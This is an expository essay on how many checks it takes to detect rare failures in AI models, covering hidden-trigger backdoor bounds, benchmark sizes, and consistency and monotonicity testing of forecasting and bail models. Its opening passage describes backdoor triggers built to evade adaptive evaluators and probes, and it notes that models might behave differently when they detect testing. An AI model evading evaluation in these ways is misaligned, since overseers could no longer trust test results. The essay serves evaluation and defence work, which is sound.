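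Srivastava assumes that someone in the deployment environment holds a secret. The model misbehaves only when an input contains two matching codes, and only the holder of the secret can make codes match on purpose. An adaptive evaluator therefore has almost no chance of seeing the misbehaviour, even though every input in use may cause it. The argument fails if the evaluator has any way to compute matching codes.

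Srivastava also considers white-box probing, in which the evaluator reads the model's internal state to guess whether an input has set off the trigger. If the probe correctly flags a share α₁ of trigger inputs and correctly clears a share α₀ of the others, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate the loss in use to within t, with probability 1 − η, from

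18 ln(12/η)/(γ²t²)

random inputs from use and as many from testing. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, this is about 61,700 of each.

The formula does not contain ε, so the number it gives does not rise as triggers become rarer. Much of this advantage comes from the samples of real use, which the passive evaluator didn't have. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 such samples and a way to score the answers would achieve the same margin without a probe. The proof also counts every test input towards the estimate of the loss on trigger inputs, although only the flagged ones contribute to it. If triggers make up one in a million test inputs, 61,700 test inputs will probably not include any, so the stated number is too low when triggers are rare, which is the case that matters most here. A probe is more useful to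 someone who can monitor the model's internal state in use but cannot judge its answers there.

### How much a clean result should change one's mind

An upper bound does not say how far a clean result should shift an evaluator's opinion. Kaur calculates this by comparing two hypotheses, a high failure rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio of n clean answers is

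Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n,

and multiplying the prior odds of the high rate by Λ gives the new odds. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%, so the test has hardly changed anything. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result brings the probability down to about 7%.

The number of clean answers needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the evaluator should release it only after those odds have fallen a hundredfold. The table gives Kaur's figures for r = 1/2 and the number of checks needed to catch a failure.

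| Aim | Rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of catching a failure | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Clean result cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Clean result cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur also compares a clean result with a test that finds exactly one failure. For 520 prompts, the clean result is stronger evidence if the higher of the two rates is above about 1 in 750. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, a single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result. These comparisons concern only which of the two failure rates is more likely. For a consistency rule that holds without exception, one violation proves that the model has made a mistake, whatever its violation rate.

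Kaur then audits eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to catch a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% probability, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. A model that fails at that lower rate would pass every AdvBench prompt 59% of the time and all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If an old model fails 1% of the time and a new one fails half as often, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts per model, which is more than any of the suites has.

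The audit uses only the size of each suite and assumed failure rates, so it does not measure how good the prompts are. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Still, by this calculation, a perfect score on any of them is weak evidence about failures as rare as 1 in 10,000.

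Kaur concludes that no benchmark of feasible size can certify the rarest kinds of harm, and gives 100,000 independent trials as an example of a feasible limit. Consistency checks may raise that limit by a factor of ten or a hundred. Judging whether an answer is harmful can take an expert, but checking the date rule only requires comparing two numbers, so a million checks take little work beyond generating the model's answers. Even with the higher limit, violations can easily be too rare to detect reliably.

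### Correlated checks

These figures assume independent checks, but evaluators often write a few templates and generate many similar prompts from each. A model that handles one version of a question well will probably handle the others well too, so the later versions add less information.

The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (c − 1)ρ, to get the effective sample size. Here c is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten, with ρ = 0.1. If failures are rare, this correlation means that when one prompt in a family fails, any other prompt in that family fails about 10% of the time. The design effect is 1.9, and the effective sample size is 274. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the effective sample size would be 153.

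Kaur advises against putting 274 into the formula for the upper bound, because the design effect is an approximation based on variance and the formula requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, accounts for the correlation directly. For the 52 families it gives an upper bound of about 0.82%, so using 274 in the formula, which gives 1.09%, overstates the effect of the correlation. Ignoring the correlation gives 0.57%, which is too low.

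Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur cites a test in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 that used 328 prompts, with five answers to each. Four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This result allows an estimate of how many prompts can produce such a response, but not of how many of the 1,640 answers were such responses. Similarly, an evaluator of a forecasting model should be careful about counting a thousand date comparisons for one event as a thousand independent checks.

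### When fewer checks are enough

The 1/ε law can fail if violations have a structure that the evaluator can use. In ordinary numerical software, for example, the inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that exploits this by generating several random candidates for each test and running the one farthest from all earlier tests. On most of 12 programs with planted errors, it needed 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

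*An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) shows that even a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failing region, but not its location, can't reduce the average number of tests to the first failure by more than half compared with random testing. If the region fills one of 100 equal blocks, trying each block once finds it after about 50 tests on average, while random testing with repetition takes 100. For a violation rate of one in a million, the average is still about half a million tests.

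Knowing where violations are likely to be helps much more. Suppose half of a forecasting model's violations concern elections, which make up only 1% of the checks. The violation rate among election questions is then 50 times the overall rate, so an evaluator who checks only those questions needs about 60,000 checks instead of three million. Guided search uses the model's earlier answers to look for such concentrations. Many methods for detecting hidden triggers in AI models also rely on structure, such as clusters in the model's internal activity. Srivastava designed the scattered trigger to defeat these methods, and says the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

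A few trials can also be enough if each one sharply separates bad models from acceptable ones. Kaur replaces the failure rate per prompt with two probabilities: q₁, that a testing procedure finds a failure in a bad model, and q₀, that it finds one in an acceptable model. Finding no failure multiplies the odds that the model is bad by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If a team of skilled testers would find failures in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, one attempt that finds none cuts the odds ninefold. If bad models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to cut the odds as much.

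A high success rate is not enough by itself. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five unsuccessful campaigns would provide less evidence than the single one above. Kaur also stresses that a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the testers choose each prompt based on the last answer. The probabilities in these examples are illustrative, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report q₁. They could measure it by running the procedure on a model known to have the fault, though this would overestimate q₁ if the model under test can detect that it is being tested.

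To test how well a procedure detects inconsistency, an evaluator could plant violations in a copy of the forecasting model and count how often the procedure finds them. The result would depend heavily on how the evaluator planted them. If a hash function scatters them at a rate of one in a million, every procedure needs about 2.3 million queries to reach q₁ = 0.9.

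## Choosing which inputs to compare when answers must follow an order

An evaluator needs fewer checks when the violation rate is higher, and that rate depends on which inputs the evaluator compares. When a rule requires answers to follow an order, choosing better pairs can raise the violation rate for the same model from one in several thousand to one in two.

Suppose the forecasting model gives a probability for one event on each of 4,096 consecutive days, a little over eleven years. Rank its answers from 1, the lowest, to 4,096. A consistent model produces the list 1, 2, 3, …, 4,096. Here are three inconsistent ones:

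- **Swapped halves:** 2,049, …, 4,096, 1, …, 2,048.
- **Swapped neighbours:** 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, and so on.
- **Swapped blocks:** 33, …, 64, 1, …, 32, then 97, …, 128, 65, …, 96, and so on, with the two halves of every block of 64 in the wrong order.

All three have distance 1/2. Each splits into 2,048 separate pairs of days whose answers are in the wrong order, and at least one answer in every pair has to change. The table shows how often different checks find a violation.

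| List | Two neighbouring days | Two random days | One binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped halves | 1 in 4,095 | 1 in 2 | at least 1 in 2 |
| Swapped blocks | 1 in 64 | 1 in 128 | at least 1 in 2 |
| Swapped neighbours | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,095 | at least 1 in 2 |

An evaluator who alternates between neighbouring days and random pairs soon catches swapped halves and swapped neighbours, but needs about 250 checks to be 95% sure of catching swapped blocks. For longer lists, if the blocks are the size that is hardest to catch, that number grows with the square root of the length. To avoid this, the evaluator has to compare days one day apart, a few days apart, a few weeks apart and so on. If each gap is twice the one before, 12 gaps cover the whole list.

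### Testing by binary search

Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Spot-Checkers*, looked for a way to check the output of a sorting program without reading all of it. One of their testers compares a random entry with others at each of these distances. Another is simpler and uses binary search, the usual way to look something up in a sorted list. For the date rule it works as follows:

1. Pick a random date and ask the model for its probability.
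2. Search for that probability as if the answers were in order. Query the middle date, continue in the earlier half if its answer is too high and in the later half if it is too low, and repeat.
3. Reject the model if the search does not end at the date picked in step 1.
4. Accept the model if about 3/ε such searches all succeed.

If two dates have the same probability, the tester treats the later one as higher. A consistent model therefore always passes.

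To see why the tester catches inconsistent models, call a date good if the search for its answer ends at that date. The searches for any two good dates start at the same middle date and separate either at one of the two dates or at a date between them. At that point, the search for the earlier date's answer did not move to later dates, so this answer is no higher than the one at the separating date. By the same reasoning, the later date's answer is no lower. The answers at the two good dates are therefore in the right order, even if the tester never compared them directly.

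The good dates therefore form a consistent list by themselves. Changing only the answers at the bad dates, for example by copying the answer from the nearest good date, makes the whole list consistent. So if the list is ε-far from consistent, at least a fraction ε of the dates are bad, and each search starts from a bad date with probability at least ε.

With ε = 0.05, the probability that 60 searches all miss is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A search among 4,096 dates takes at most 12 or 13 queries, so the whole test takes fewer than 800. Comparing neighbouring days would take about 12,300 checks to catch swapped halves with the same confidence, and reading the entire list would take fewer queries than that. Binary search catches swapped halves easily because it starts at day 2,048, which has the highest answer, so a search for any later day's answer immediately goes to the wrong half.

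In general, the tester needs about log(n)/ε queries for n dates. It doesn't have to be adaptive, because the evaluator knows in advance which dates a successful search for a target date would visit. The evaluator can send all the queries at once, then check that each answer is on the correct side of the answer for the target date.

### Why the logarithm is necessary

Ergün and colleagues also proved that a tester that only compares answers with each other needs on the order of log n queries. Eldar Fischer later extended this to testers that use the answers' actual values. Belovs's *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (2018) gives a more direct proof, which also explains where the three lists above come from.

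The days, numbered from 0 to 4,095, can each be written with 12 binary digits. Starting from a consistent list of answers, we choose one digit and move every answer to the day whose number differs only in that digit. Changing the first digit swaps the two halves of the list, changing the seventh swaps adjacent blocks of 32 answers, and changing the last swaps neighbouring answers.

A tester can detect the change only if it queries two days whose numbers match in every digit before the reversed one and differ in that digit. Any q days include such pairs for at most q − 1 of the digits, because sorting the days digit by digit produces a tree with q tips, which has at most q − 1 forks. With six queries, a tester covers at most five of the 12 digits, so if the reversed digit is chosen at random, the tester misses it more than half the time. Belovs also randomises the gaps between answers, so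 that the size of an answer is almost no help.

To make the bound depend on ε, Belovs places one such damaged list at a random point among many intact ones. This gives a lower bound of log(εn)/ε queries, up to a constant factor, for adaptive testers with two-sided error. Belovs then improves the binary-search idea to get a tester that matches this bound, is non-adaptive, and never rejects a consistent model. So for a single ordered list, neither adaptivity nor two-sided error reduces the number of queries by more than a constant factor.

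The proof requires answers that can take a great many values, but many forecasts are whole percentages, which can take only 101. For answers with t possible values, Belovs cites a tester that needs about log(t)/ε queries. The base-2 logarithm of 101 is less than 7, so the tester needs less than about 7/ε queries, whether the model covers 4,096 dates or a billion.

### Comparing each answer with all the others

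Each binary search compares one answer with up to 12 others. This is more efficient than using each answer once, as a similar tester that Raskhodnikova describes does. That tester draws random pairs from a fixed set of at most n log₂ n pairs of dates, chosen so that any two dates are linked directly or through one date in between. If the list is ε-far from consistent, a random pair from this set is in the wrong order with probability at least ε/(2 log₂ n), or 1 in 480 for 4,096 dates and ε = 0.05. An evaluator who draws pairs independently needs about 1,440 of them, or 2,880 queries, to be 95% sure of finding a violation.

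An evaluator can compare every pair of answers about an event. This gives q(q − 1)/2 comparisons for q answers, or 4,950 for 100 answers.

When neighbours are swapped, comparing every pair in a random sample saves many queries. Only one random pair in 4,095 is in the wrong order, so independent pairs would take about 24,600 queries to have a 95% chance of including a violation. A sample of 157 random days has about the same chance because it forms over 12,000 pairs. This is the birthday paradox, in which a fairly small group probably includes two people with the same birthday. In *Monotonicity testing*, Rubinfeld uses the same list to show that random sampling takes on the order of √n queries.

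Now suppose a model's answers are in perfect order, except that the answer for the first day is higher than all the rest. This answer conflicts with 4,095 others, so one random pair in 2,048 is in the wrong order, twice the rate for swapped neighbours. Every violation involves the first day, so a random sample can find one only if it includes that day. A sample of 111 days, which would seem large enough from the number of violating pairs alone, includes it less than 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a violation, the evaluator must read 95% of the list. If the one wrong answer is instead at a random date, a binary search has about an 11 in 4,096 chance of reading it, which is no better than 11 random queries.

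The important quantity is the largest number of violating pairs that can be chosen so that no two share an input. It is 2,048 when neighbours are swapped, but only one when every violating pair includes the first day. For yes-or-no answers, this number divided by the number of inputs equals the distance, by a theorem that *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* uses. For numerical answers, Belovs shows that this fraction is at least about half the distance.

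A list of 4,096 dates with distance 0.05 has at least 102 separate violating pairs. Comparing about 700 random answers with each other will find at least one of these pairs 95% of the time. Binary search needs about as many queries, but random sampling also works when the evaluator has only a log of random answers about the event. For a million dates, however, random sampling requires about 11,000 queries and binary search about 1,200. *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (2021) reports that random sampling generally requires on the order of √(n/ε) queries for n dates with distance ε.

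When violations are rare, reusing answers helps much less. If only one input in a million is involved in any violation, an evaluator who chooses inputs at random has to hit one of those inputs before any comparison can reveal a problem. A 95% chance of hitting one takes about three million answers, no matter how many pairs those answers form.

Answers about different events can't be compared under the date rule, so the evaluator also has to choose how many dates to ask about for each event. A thousand queries give 500 comparisons if they cover 500 events with two dates each, and 4,500 if they cover 100 events with ten dates each. Ten dates are better if most events have a few violations. But if only one event in a thousand has any, a sample of 500 events includes such an event about 39% of the time, compared with about 10% for a sample of 100.

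In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 50 questions about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as sports records. For each question, the models predicted the quantity in each of five years between 2025 and 2040. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the order of the five answers with the correct order. GPT-3.5-turbo was strongly inconsistent on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%. When violations are this common, it hardly matters which pairs an evaluator compares.

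### Rules about many yes-or-no features

Many ordering rules involve more than one quantity. Suppose a model decides whether to grant bail based on a criminal record with n yes-or-no features, such as a previous felony conviction, where each "yes" makes the record worse. The rule is that a worse record must not change the decision from denying bail to granting it. If we write 1 for denying bail and 0 for granting it, this is monotonicity for n yes-or-no inputs.

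Unlike two dates, two records often can't be ordered, because each may be worse than the other in some respect. If every feature is equally likely to be present or absent, two random records with 20 features are comparable only about 0.6% of the time, so a thousand records give about 3,200 comparable pairs out of half a million. With 50 features, a thousand records give fewer than one comparable pair on average. An evaluator therefore has to construct comparable pairs rather than rely on random sampling.

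The edge tester changes one random feature of a random record. If the model is ε-far from monotone, this reveals a violation with probability at least ε/n. Roughgarden proves this bound by repairing the model one feature at a time. For each pair of records that differ only in the current feature, he swaps the two decisions if they are in the wrong order. These swaps may move the violations that involve another feature, but they never increase their number. Checking the possible cases for four records that differ only in two features is enough to confirm this.

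One pass through all the features makes the model monotone and changes at most two answers per violating pair, so a model with V violating pairs is at most 2V changes from monotone. If its distance from monotone is at least ε, then V is at least ε2ⁿ⁻¹. There are n2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs in total, so the share in violation is at least ε/n.

This bound is close to the best possible. If a model denies bail exactly when the defendant has no previous felony, half its decisions have to change for it to follow the required order, but with 50 features, only one check in 50 involves the felony feature.

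A check that changes several features at once is more likely to include the right one. If it adds about √n features to a random record, it adds the felony about once in √n tries, or once in seven tries for 50 features. But another added feature may change the decision back. Adding far more than √n features doesn't work in general, because nearly all records have close to n/2 features. A model could deny bail whenever a record has many more than that. This would hide violations from such checks while affecting very few records.

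The edge tester dates from 1998, and for 15 years nobody improved on its n/ε queries. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri then showed that changing several features at once reduces the dependence on n to n^(7/8). In 2015 Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra introduced a tester that uses √n/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors.

For each record, let s be the number of features that reveal a violation when changed alone. The analysis of the edge tester shows that the average of s is at least on the order of ε. This bound allows all the violations to involve only a share ε/n of the records, if s is close to n for each of them. Khot, Minzer and Safra proved that even the average of √s is at least about ε, so this share must be at least about ε/√n. *Directed Hypercube Routing, a Generalized Lehman-Ron Theorem, and Monotonicity Testing* (2024) traces how successively stronger inequalities of this kind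 led to better testers.

The older tester may still be the better choice when violations are rare. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer tester's √n/ε² queries are fewer than the older tester's n/ε only when n is above 1/ε². This threshold is 100 features for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

### A secret feature that defeats adaptive testers

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues settled an open question by proving that an adaptive tester cannot do much better than √n queries. They describe two kinds of model, one monotone and one far from monotone, that no tester can tell apart with many fewer queries. By Yao's principle, this rules out every randomised strategy that uses so few.

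Both kinds begin by sorting records into an enormous number of groups:

1. Draw 2^√n random lists of √n features each. A record goes with a list if it has every feature on that list but not every feature on any other.
2. Divide the records that go with each list by drawing new lists. This time a record goes with a list if it has none of the features on it, and at least one feature from each of the others.
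3. Continue in this way, alternating between the two kinds of list, for a fixed number of levels.

In the monotone model, a coin toss for each final group decides whether everyone in it gets bail or nobody does. The other model uses one secret feature, chosen at random, in every group, and a coin toss for each group decides whether the model denies bail to those who have the feature or to those who lack it. So in about half the groups, adding the secret feature to a record gets the defendant released. Records that match no list, or several, receive fixed decisions that keep the first model monotone.

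The two models look the same until the evaluator queries two records from the same group that differ in the secret feature. Such records are difficult to find because removing many more than √n features from a record will almost certainly remove one that its group requires, and adding many more than √n will almost certainly add one that its group forbids. Each query can therefore test only about √n features, so it takes about √n queries to cover all n.

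An adaptive evaluator can use fewer queries by removing features in batches and observing when the record stays in its group. This identifies features that the group does not require, and the evaluator can later change many of them at once. In earlier versions of the construction, an evaluator using this strategy could tell the models apart with about n^(1/4) queries when there was one level of lists and about n^(1/3) when there were two. Adding a third level did not help because each group had its own secret feature, so an evaluator could change the same batch of features in many groups and have a new chance of success in each.

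Chen and colleagues closed this loophole by using the same secret feature everywhere, so a tester learns nothing new by testing a feature again in another group. With 2ℓ levels, an adaptive tester needs about n^(1/2 − 1/(4ℓ+2)) queries, up to logarithmic factors. This is n^(1/3) for two levels and about n^0.46 for twelve.

This means an adaptive tester can do at most very slightly better than a non-adaptive one. Chen and colleagues show that a tester limited to a fixed number of adaptive rounds needs √n queries up to logarithmic factors, the same as a non-adaptive one. An evaluator who wants a guarantee for every possible model therefore loses little by sending all the queries in one batch. Adaptive search may still help on ordinary models, which are unlikely to have a structure like this.

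### Testing bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested the bail rule on GPT-3.5-turbo, using the records of 1,560 real suspects. For each suspect, they wrote five milder and five harsher versions of the record by changing one or two of four entries: the charge and the numbers of previous crimes, juvenile misdemeanours and juvenile felonies. For 78 suspects, or 5%, at least one version moved the decision in the wrong direction. Only ten of these cases were switches between yes and no, and the others involved the answer "undecided".

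Earlier studies asked whether the suspect would reoffend. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead because, beyond some point, an additional crime might conceivably make reoffending less likely. An apparent violation would then not prove a mistake. They also asked about reoffending and found similar inconsistencies.

With only four entries, the dependence on n hardly matters. Some of the entries are counts instead of yes-or-no features, but Belovs cites a tester for d features with m ordered levels each that needs about d log(m)/ε queries. For four features with 16 levels each, d log₂ m is 16, so the number of queries depends mainly on ε. *Improved Monotonicity Testers via Hypercube Embeddings* (2022) extends the square-root tester to features with several levels, but its number of queries grows with m³, which is 4,096 for 16 levels, so it is useful for records with many features and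 few levels. A case file written in prose could easily contain hundreds of relevant details, and n would then matter a great deal.

Every milder version of a record is comparable with every harsher one, so reusing the model's answers gives 25 more pairs per suspect without new queries. But these pairs can't reveal a problem with any further suspects, because if the model denies bail for a milder version and grants it for a harsher one, its decision on the original record must conflict with one of the two. Comparing different suspects of the same sex and age who face the same charge could reveal new violations.

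An evaluator could also ask for a risk score instead of a decision. Scores can reveal violations that don't appear in decisions, but they are harder to test in the worst case. Roughgarden shows that once the answers can take about √n different values, even an adaptive tester needs on the order of n queries, so the edge tester is close to optimal.

The theorems that convert violation rates into distances also assume particular distributions of records. *Improved Monotonicity Testers via Hypercube Embeddings* allows features to be rare, as serious convictions are, but still requires them to be independent and all equally likely. In real records, someone with a juvenile felony is more likely to have other convictions. The 5% figure therefore gives no upper bound on the model's distance from consistency over the records a court would see, but it does give a lower bound for the records in the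 test. If the 78 violating pairs have no records in common, at least 78 of the 17,160 decisions (about 0.5%) have to change to remove the violations.

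## Testing additive rules with a constant number of queries

The number of queries needed to test an ordering rule grows with the number of dates or features, but for some rules about sums it depends only on ε.

Suppose a lamp has n switches. Some of them are dead, and flipping any of the others always changes whether the lamp is on. The lamp is off when every switch is down. We don't know which switches are dead, and we ask a model whether the lamp is on for various settings of the switches. If we write 1 for "up" and "on" and 0 for "down" and "off", the correct answers form a linear function f, which means that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all settings x and y, with addition modulo 2. A switch is up in x + y if it is up in exactly one of x and y.

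The test that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced in 1993 checks this equation at random:

1. Draw two settings x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Ask the model for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Reject the model if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y).

A model of two switches answers "on" only when both are up. It differs from the nearest linear functions, such as the one that always answers "off", at one of the four settings, so its distance is 1/4. Of the 16 ways to draw x and y, ten pass the check because x and y are equal or at least one of them is 00. In the other six, x, y and x + y are the settings 01, 10 and 11 in some order, so exactly one of the three answers is "on" and the check fails. The violation rate is 6/16, or 3/8, which is higher than the distance.

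### Why the violation rate is at least the distance

O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, presents a short proof by Mihir Bellare and colleagues that this holds for every function. It begins by writing the answers 0 and 1 as +1 and −1, so that adding answers modulo 2 becomes multiplying them. For each set S of switches, let χ_S be the linear function for a lamp on which exactly the switches in S work. The Fourier coefficient

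f̂(S) = average over all x of f(x)χ_S(x)

measures how well f agrees with χ_S. The product is 1 where they agree and −1 where they differ, so f̂(S) = 1 − 2·dist(f, χ_S).

Any two different functions χ_S agree on exactly half of all settings, so they are perpendicular as vectors. Therefore f is the sum of all the terms f̂(S)χ_S, and the squares of the coefficients f̂(S) add up to 1.

A check passes when f(x)f(y)f(x + y) = 1, so the probability of passing is 1/2 plus half the average of this product. We now replace each f with its sum of terms. Because χ_S(x + y) = χ_S(x)χ_S(y), every term that combines different sets averages to zero, and only the cubes remain:

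Pr[pass] = 1/2 + 1/2 · Σ f̂(S)³ ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 · max f̂(S) = 1 − δ,

where δ is the distance to the nearest linear function. The inequality holds because each cube is at most the largest coefficient times a square, and the squares add up to 1. The model with two switches has coefficients 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. Their cubes add up to 1/4, so a check passes with probability 5/8, as we counted.

The violation rate is also at most 3δ, because a check can fail only if at least one of its three answers differs from the nearest linear function, and each of the three settings is uniformly random. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states both bounds, up to constant factors. If 3% of checks fail, the distance δ is between 1% and 3%. For monotonicity, the corresponding range widened with the number of features.

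If a model is 0.01-far from linear, 299 checks (897 queries) find a violation with 95% probability, whether the lamp has 50 switches or 5,000. But rarer errors take proportionally more queries. If one answer in a million is wrong and the errors are scattered, each check's three queries give it three chances to include an error, so about a million checks, or three million queries, are enough. An evaluator who knew every correct answer and tested random settings would need just as many.

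Using more settings in each check does not change the total number of queries. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023) analyses a version that adds up the answers for several random settings and compares the result with the answer for the sum of those settings. When the distance is small, the violation rate grows in proportion to the number of settings, but so does the number of queries per check.

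This rule can be tested even from a log of answers to random queries. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) notes that a tester with this kind of access, called sample access, needs on the order of n + 1/ε answers. About n such answers are enough to determine the only linear function that could fit, and the tester checks the remaining answers against it.

### How local checks detect errors anywhere

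A consistency check compares an answer with a value that other answers imply for it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the negation rule, under which a 70% probability that an event will not happen implies a 30% probability that it will. This rule gives each answer only one implied value, whereas linearity gives f(x) an implied value f(y) + f(x + y) for each of the 2ⁿ settings y.

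Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers and breaks the negation rule for 10% of events. Changing one answer in each of these pairs repairs the model without affecting any other pair, so the distance is 5%, half the violation rate. Testing this rule also takes only about 1/ε queries, but for the trivial reason that the rule applies to each pair separately. If the answers about an event and its negation are both wrong, the pair passes, and checking other pairs cannot reveal the mistake.

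Wrong answers are much easier to detect under linearity. If f(x) is wrong and every other answer is right, nearly all the checks that include x fail. For all of them to pass, one answer in each pair y and x + y would also have to be wrong, so half of all the answers would be wrong. But changing an answer to repair one check could break others, because each answer appears in so many checks. It is therefore not obvious that a model with few violations is close to a linear function, but the Fourier proof shows that it is.

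Checks can rarely find a violation even when every input takes part in many of them. Suppose all answers should be the same, and the inputs form two groups of 1,000. An evaluator can compare any two inputs in the same group, but only one pair across the groups. If a model answers yes throughout one group and no throughout the other, its distance is 1/2, but the evaluator finds a violation in only about one check in a million.

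*High Dimensional Expanders and Property Testing* (Kaufman and Lubotzky, 2013) gives the exact condition for this rule. The inputs are points in a network, and the available comparisons are the links between them. The violation rate is at least c times the distance for every function if and only if the network is an expander with constant c. In such a network, if a set contains a fraction s of the inputs, with s at most 1/2, then at least a fraction cs of the links lead out of it. A long chain is a poor expander because only one link joins its two halves, and comparing neighbouring dates misses swapped halves for much the same reason.

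The linearity test also relies on x, y and x + y each being uniformly random. Arora and colleagues stress the importance of all queries having the same distribution. If each switch is up only 10% of the time in realistic questions, each switch in x + y is up 18% of the time, so x + y is no longer a typical question. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies tests for such distributions.

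Symmetry guarantees good checks for a large class of rules. For functions of n numbers modulo a prime, *Every locally characterized affine-invariant property is testable* (2012) proves that a constant number of queries is enough to test any rule if small checks fully define it and every affine change of variables preserves it. Such changes can move any input to any other, so no input has a special place in the rule. Monotonicity doesn't meet the second condition because replacing a feature with the sum of two features can destroy the order.

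### Interactions and numerical answers

In a linear function, each input has a separate effect. A polynomial of degree 2 also allows pairs of inputs to interact. For example, two convictions together might raise a risk score by more than the sum of their separate effects. A polynomial of degree d allows interactions among up to d inputs.

The original test doesn't work for numerical scores based on yes-or-no features, since adding two records that share a feature gives a 2, which is not a valid entry. *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids* (Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan, 2017) gives a different test for polynomials of degree d. It repeatedly picks two features at random and sets them to be always equal or always opposite, until k free choices remain, where k depends only on d. It then queries all 2ᵏ remaining records and checks whether their scores fit a polynomial of degree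 d. The number of queries therefore doesn't depend on the number of features.

*Low-Degree Testing Over Boolean Slices* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) extended this to inputs in which exactly half the entries are 1, such as teams of 11 chosen from 22 players. Its tester pairs the players at random and considers only teams with one player from each pair. This leaves 11 independent choices, so the earlier method applies. The number of queries is constant for a fixed degree d but can be large. When the answers are bits, it is at least on the order of 2^d, which is 1,024 for degree 10.

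Arora and colleagues also test whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) when the inputs are real numbers, using about 1/ε queries even if the input distribution is unknown. Their test assumes exact answers, while *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (2022) allows each answer to be off by a small amount. One step of the 2022 test compares an answer with the value that other answers imply, and its allowed margin grows with n^1.5, where n is the number of inputs. With 50 inputs and answers rounded to whole percentages, this margin is over 2,600 percentage points, so an evaluator testing probabilities would have to rely on the other steps. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) uses this tester as one step in checking whether a function is linear and depends on at most k inputs. The full check takes about k log k + 1/ε queries.

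### Adding up probabilities

Additivity of probabilities has a similar structure, and testing it gives an equally strong guarantee for one kind of question. Suppose we ask the forecasting model for the probability p(s, t) that the first crewed Mars landing will happen between dates s and t. For any dates r < s < t, the true probabilities satisfy p(r, t) = p(r, s) + p(s, t). We can test whether the model's answers do too by drawing three dates at random and asking about the three intervals between them.

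Kaufman and Lubotzky prove that, for answers of 0 and 1, the violation rate of such a triangle test is at least the distance, and their argument also works for probabilities. For any date u, the model's answers for the intervals that start or end at u determine a complete additive table, because the value for any interval from s to t follows from the two answers that connect s and t to u. The table differs from the model's answer for that interval exactly when the check on s, t and u fails. Averaged over all u, the share of answers that differ is at most the violation rate, so at least one of these tables is within that distance of the model.

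A thousand dates form 499,500 intervals. If at least 1% of the answers have to change to make them additive, 299 checks find a violation with 95% probability, and a million dates would need the same number of checks. Rounding causes little trouble, because if we let each sum be off by 1.5 percentage points, the same argument gives an additive table within 1.5 points of the model's answers for all but a small share of intervals. That table may contain negative probabilities, however, so the date rule still needs its own test, in which the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of dates.

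The evaluator must also be able to ask about enough intervals. Kaufman and Lubotzky show that no constant number of queries works for 0-and-1 answers if the available pairs form a network without short loops, because any small set of answers then looks consistent.

When an event can be any combination of m outcomes, its coherent probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. Coherent probabilities are therefore polynomials of degree 1, and the theorem of Bafna and colleagues covers their additivity. A more obvious check would rarely include a typical combination. It places each outcome at random in event A, event B or neither, then compares P(A) + P(B) with P(A or B). With 300 outcomes, A and B contain about 100 each and their union about 200, while nearly all combinations contain between 125 and 175.

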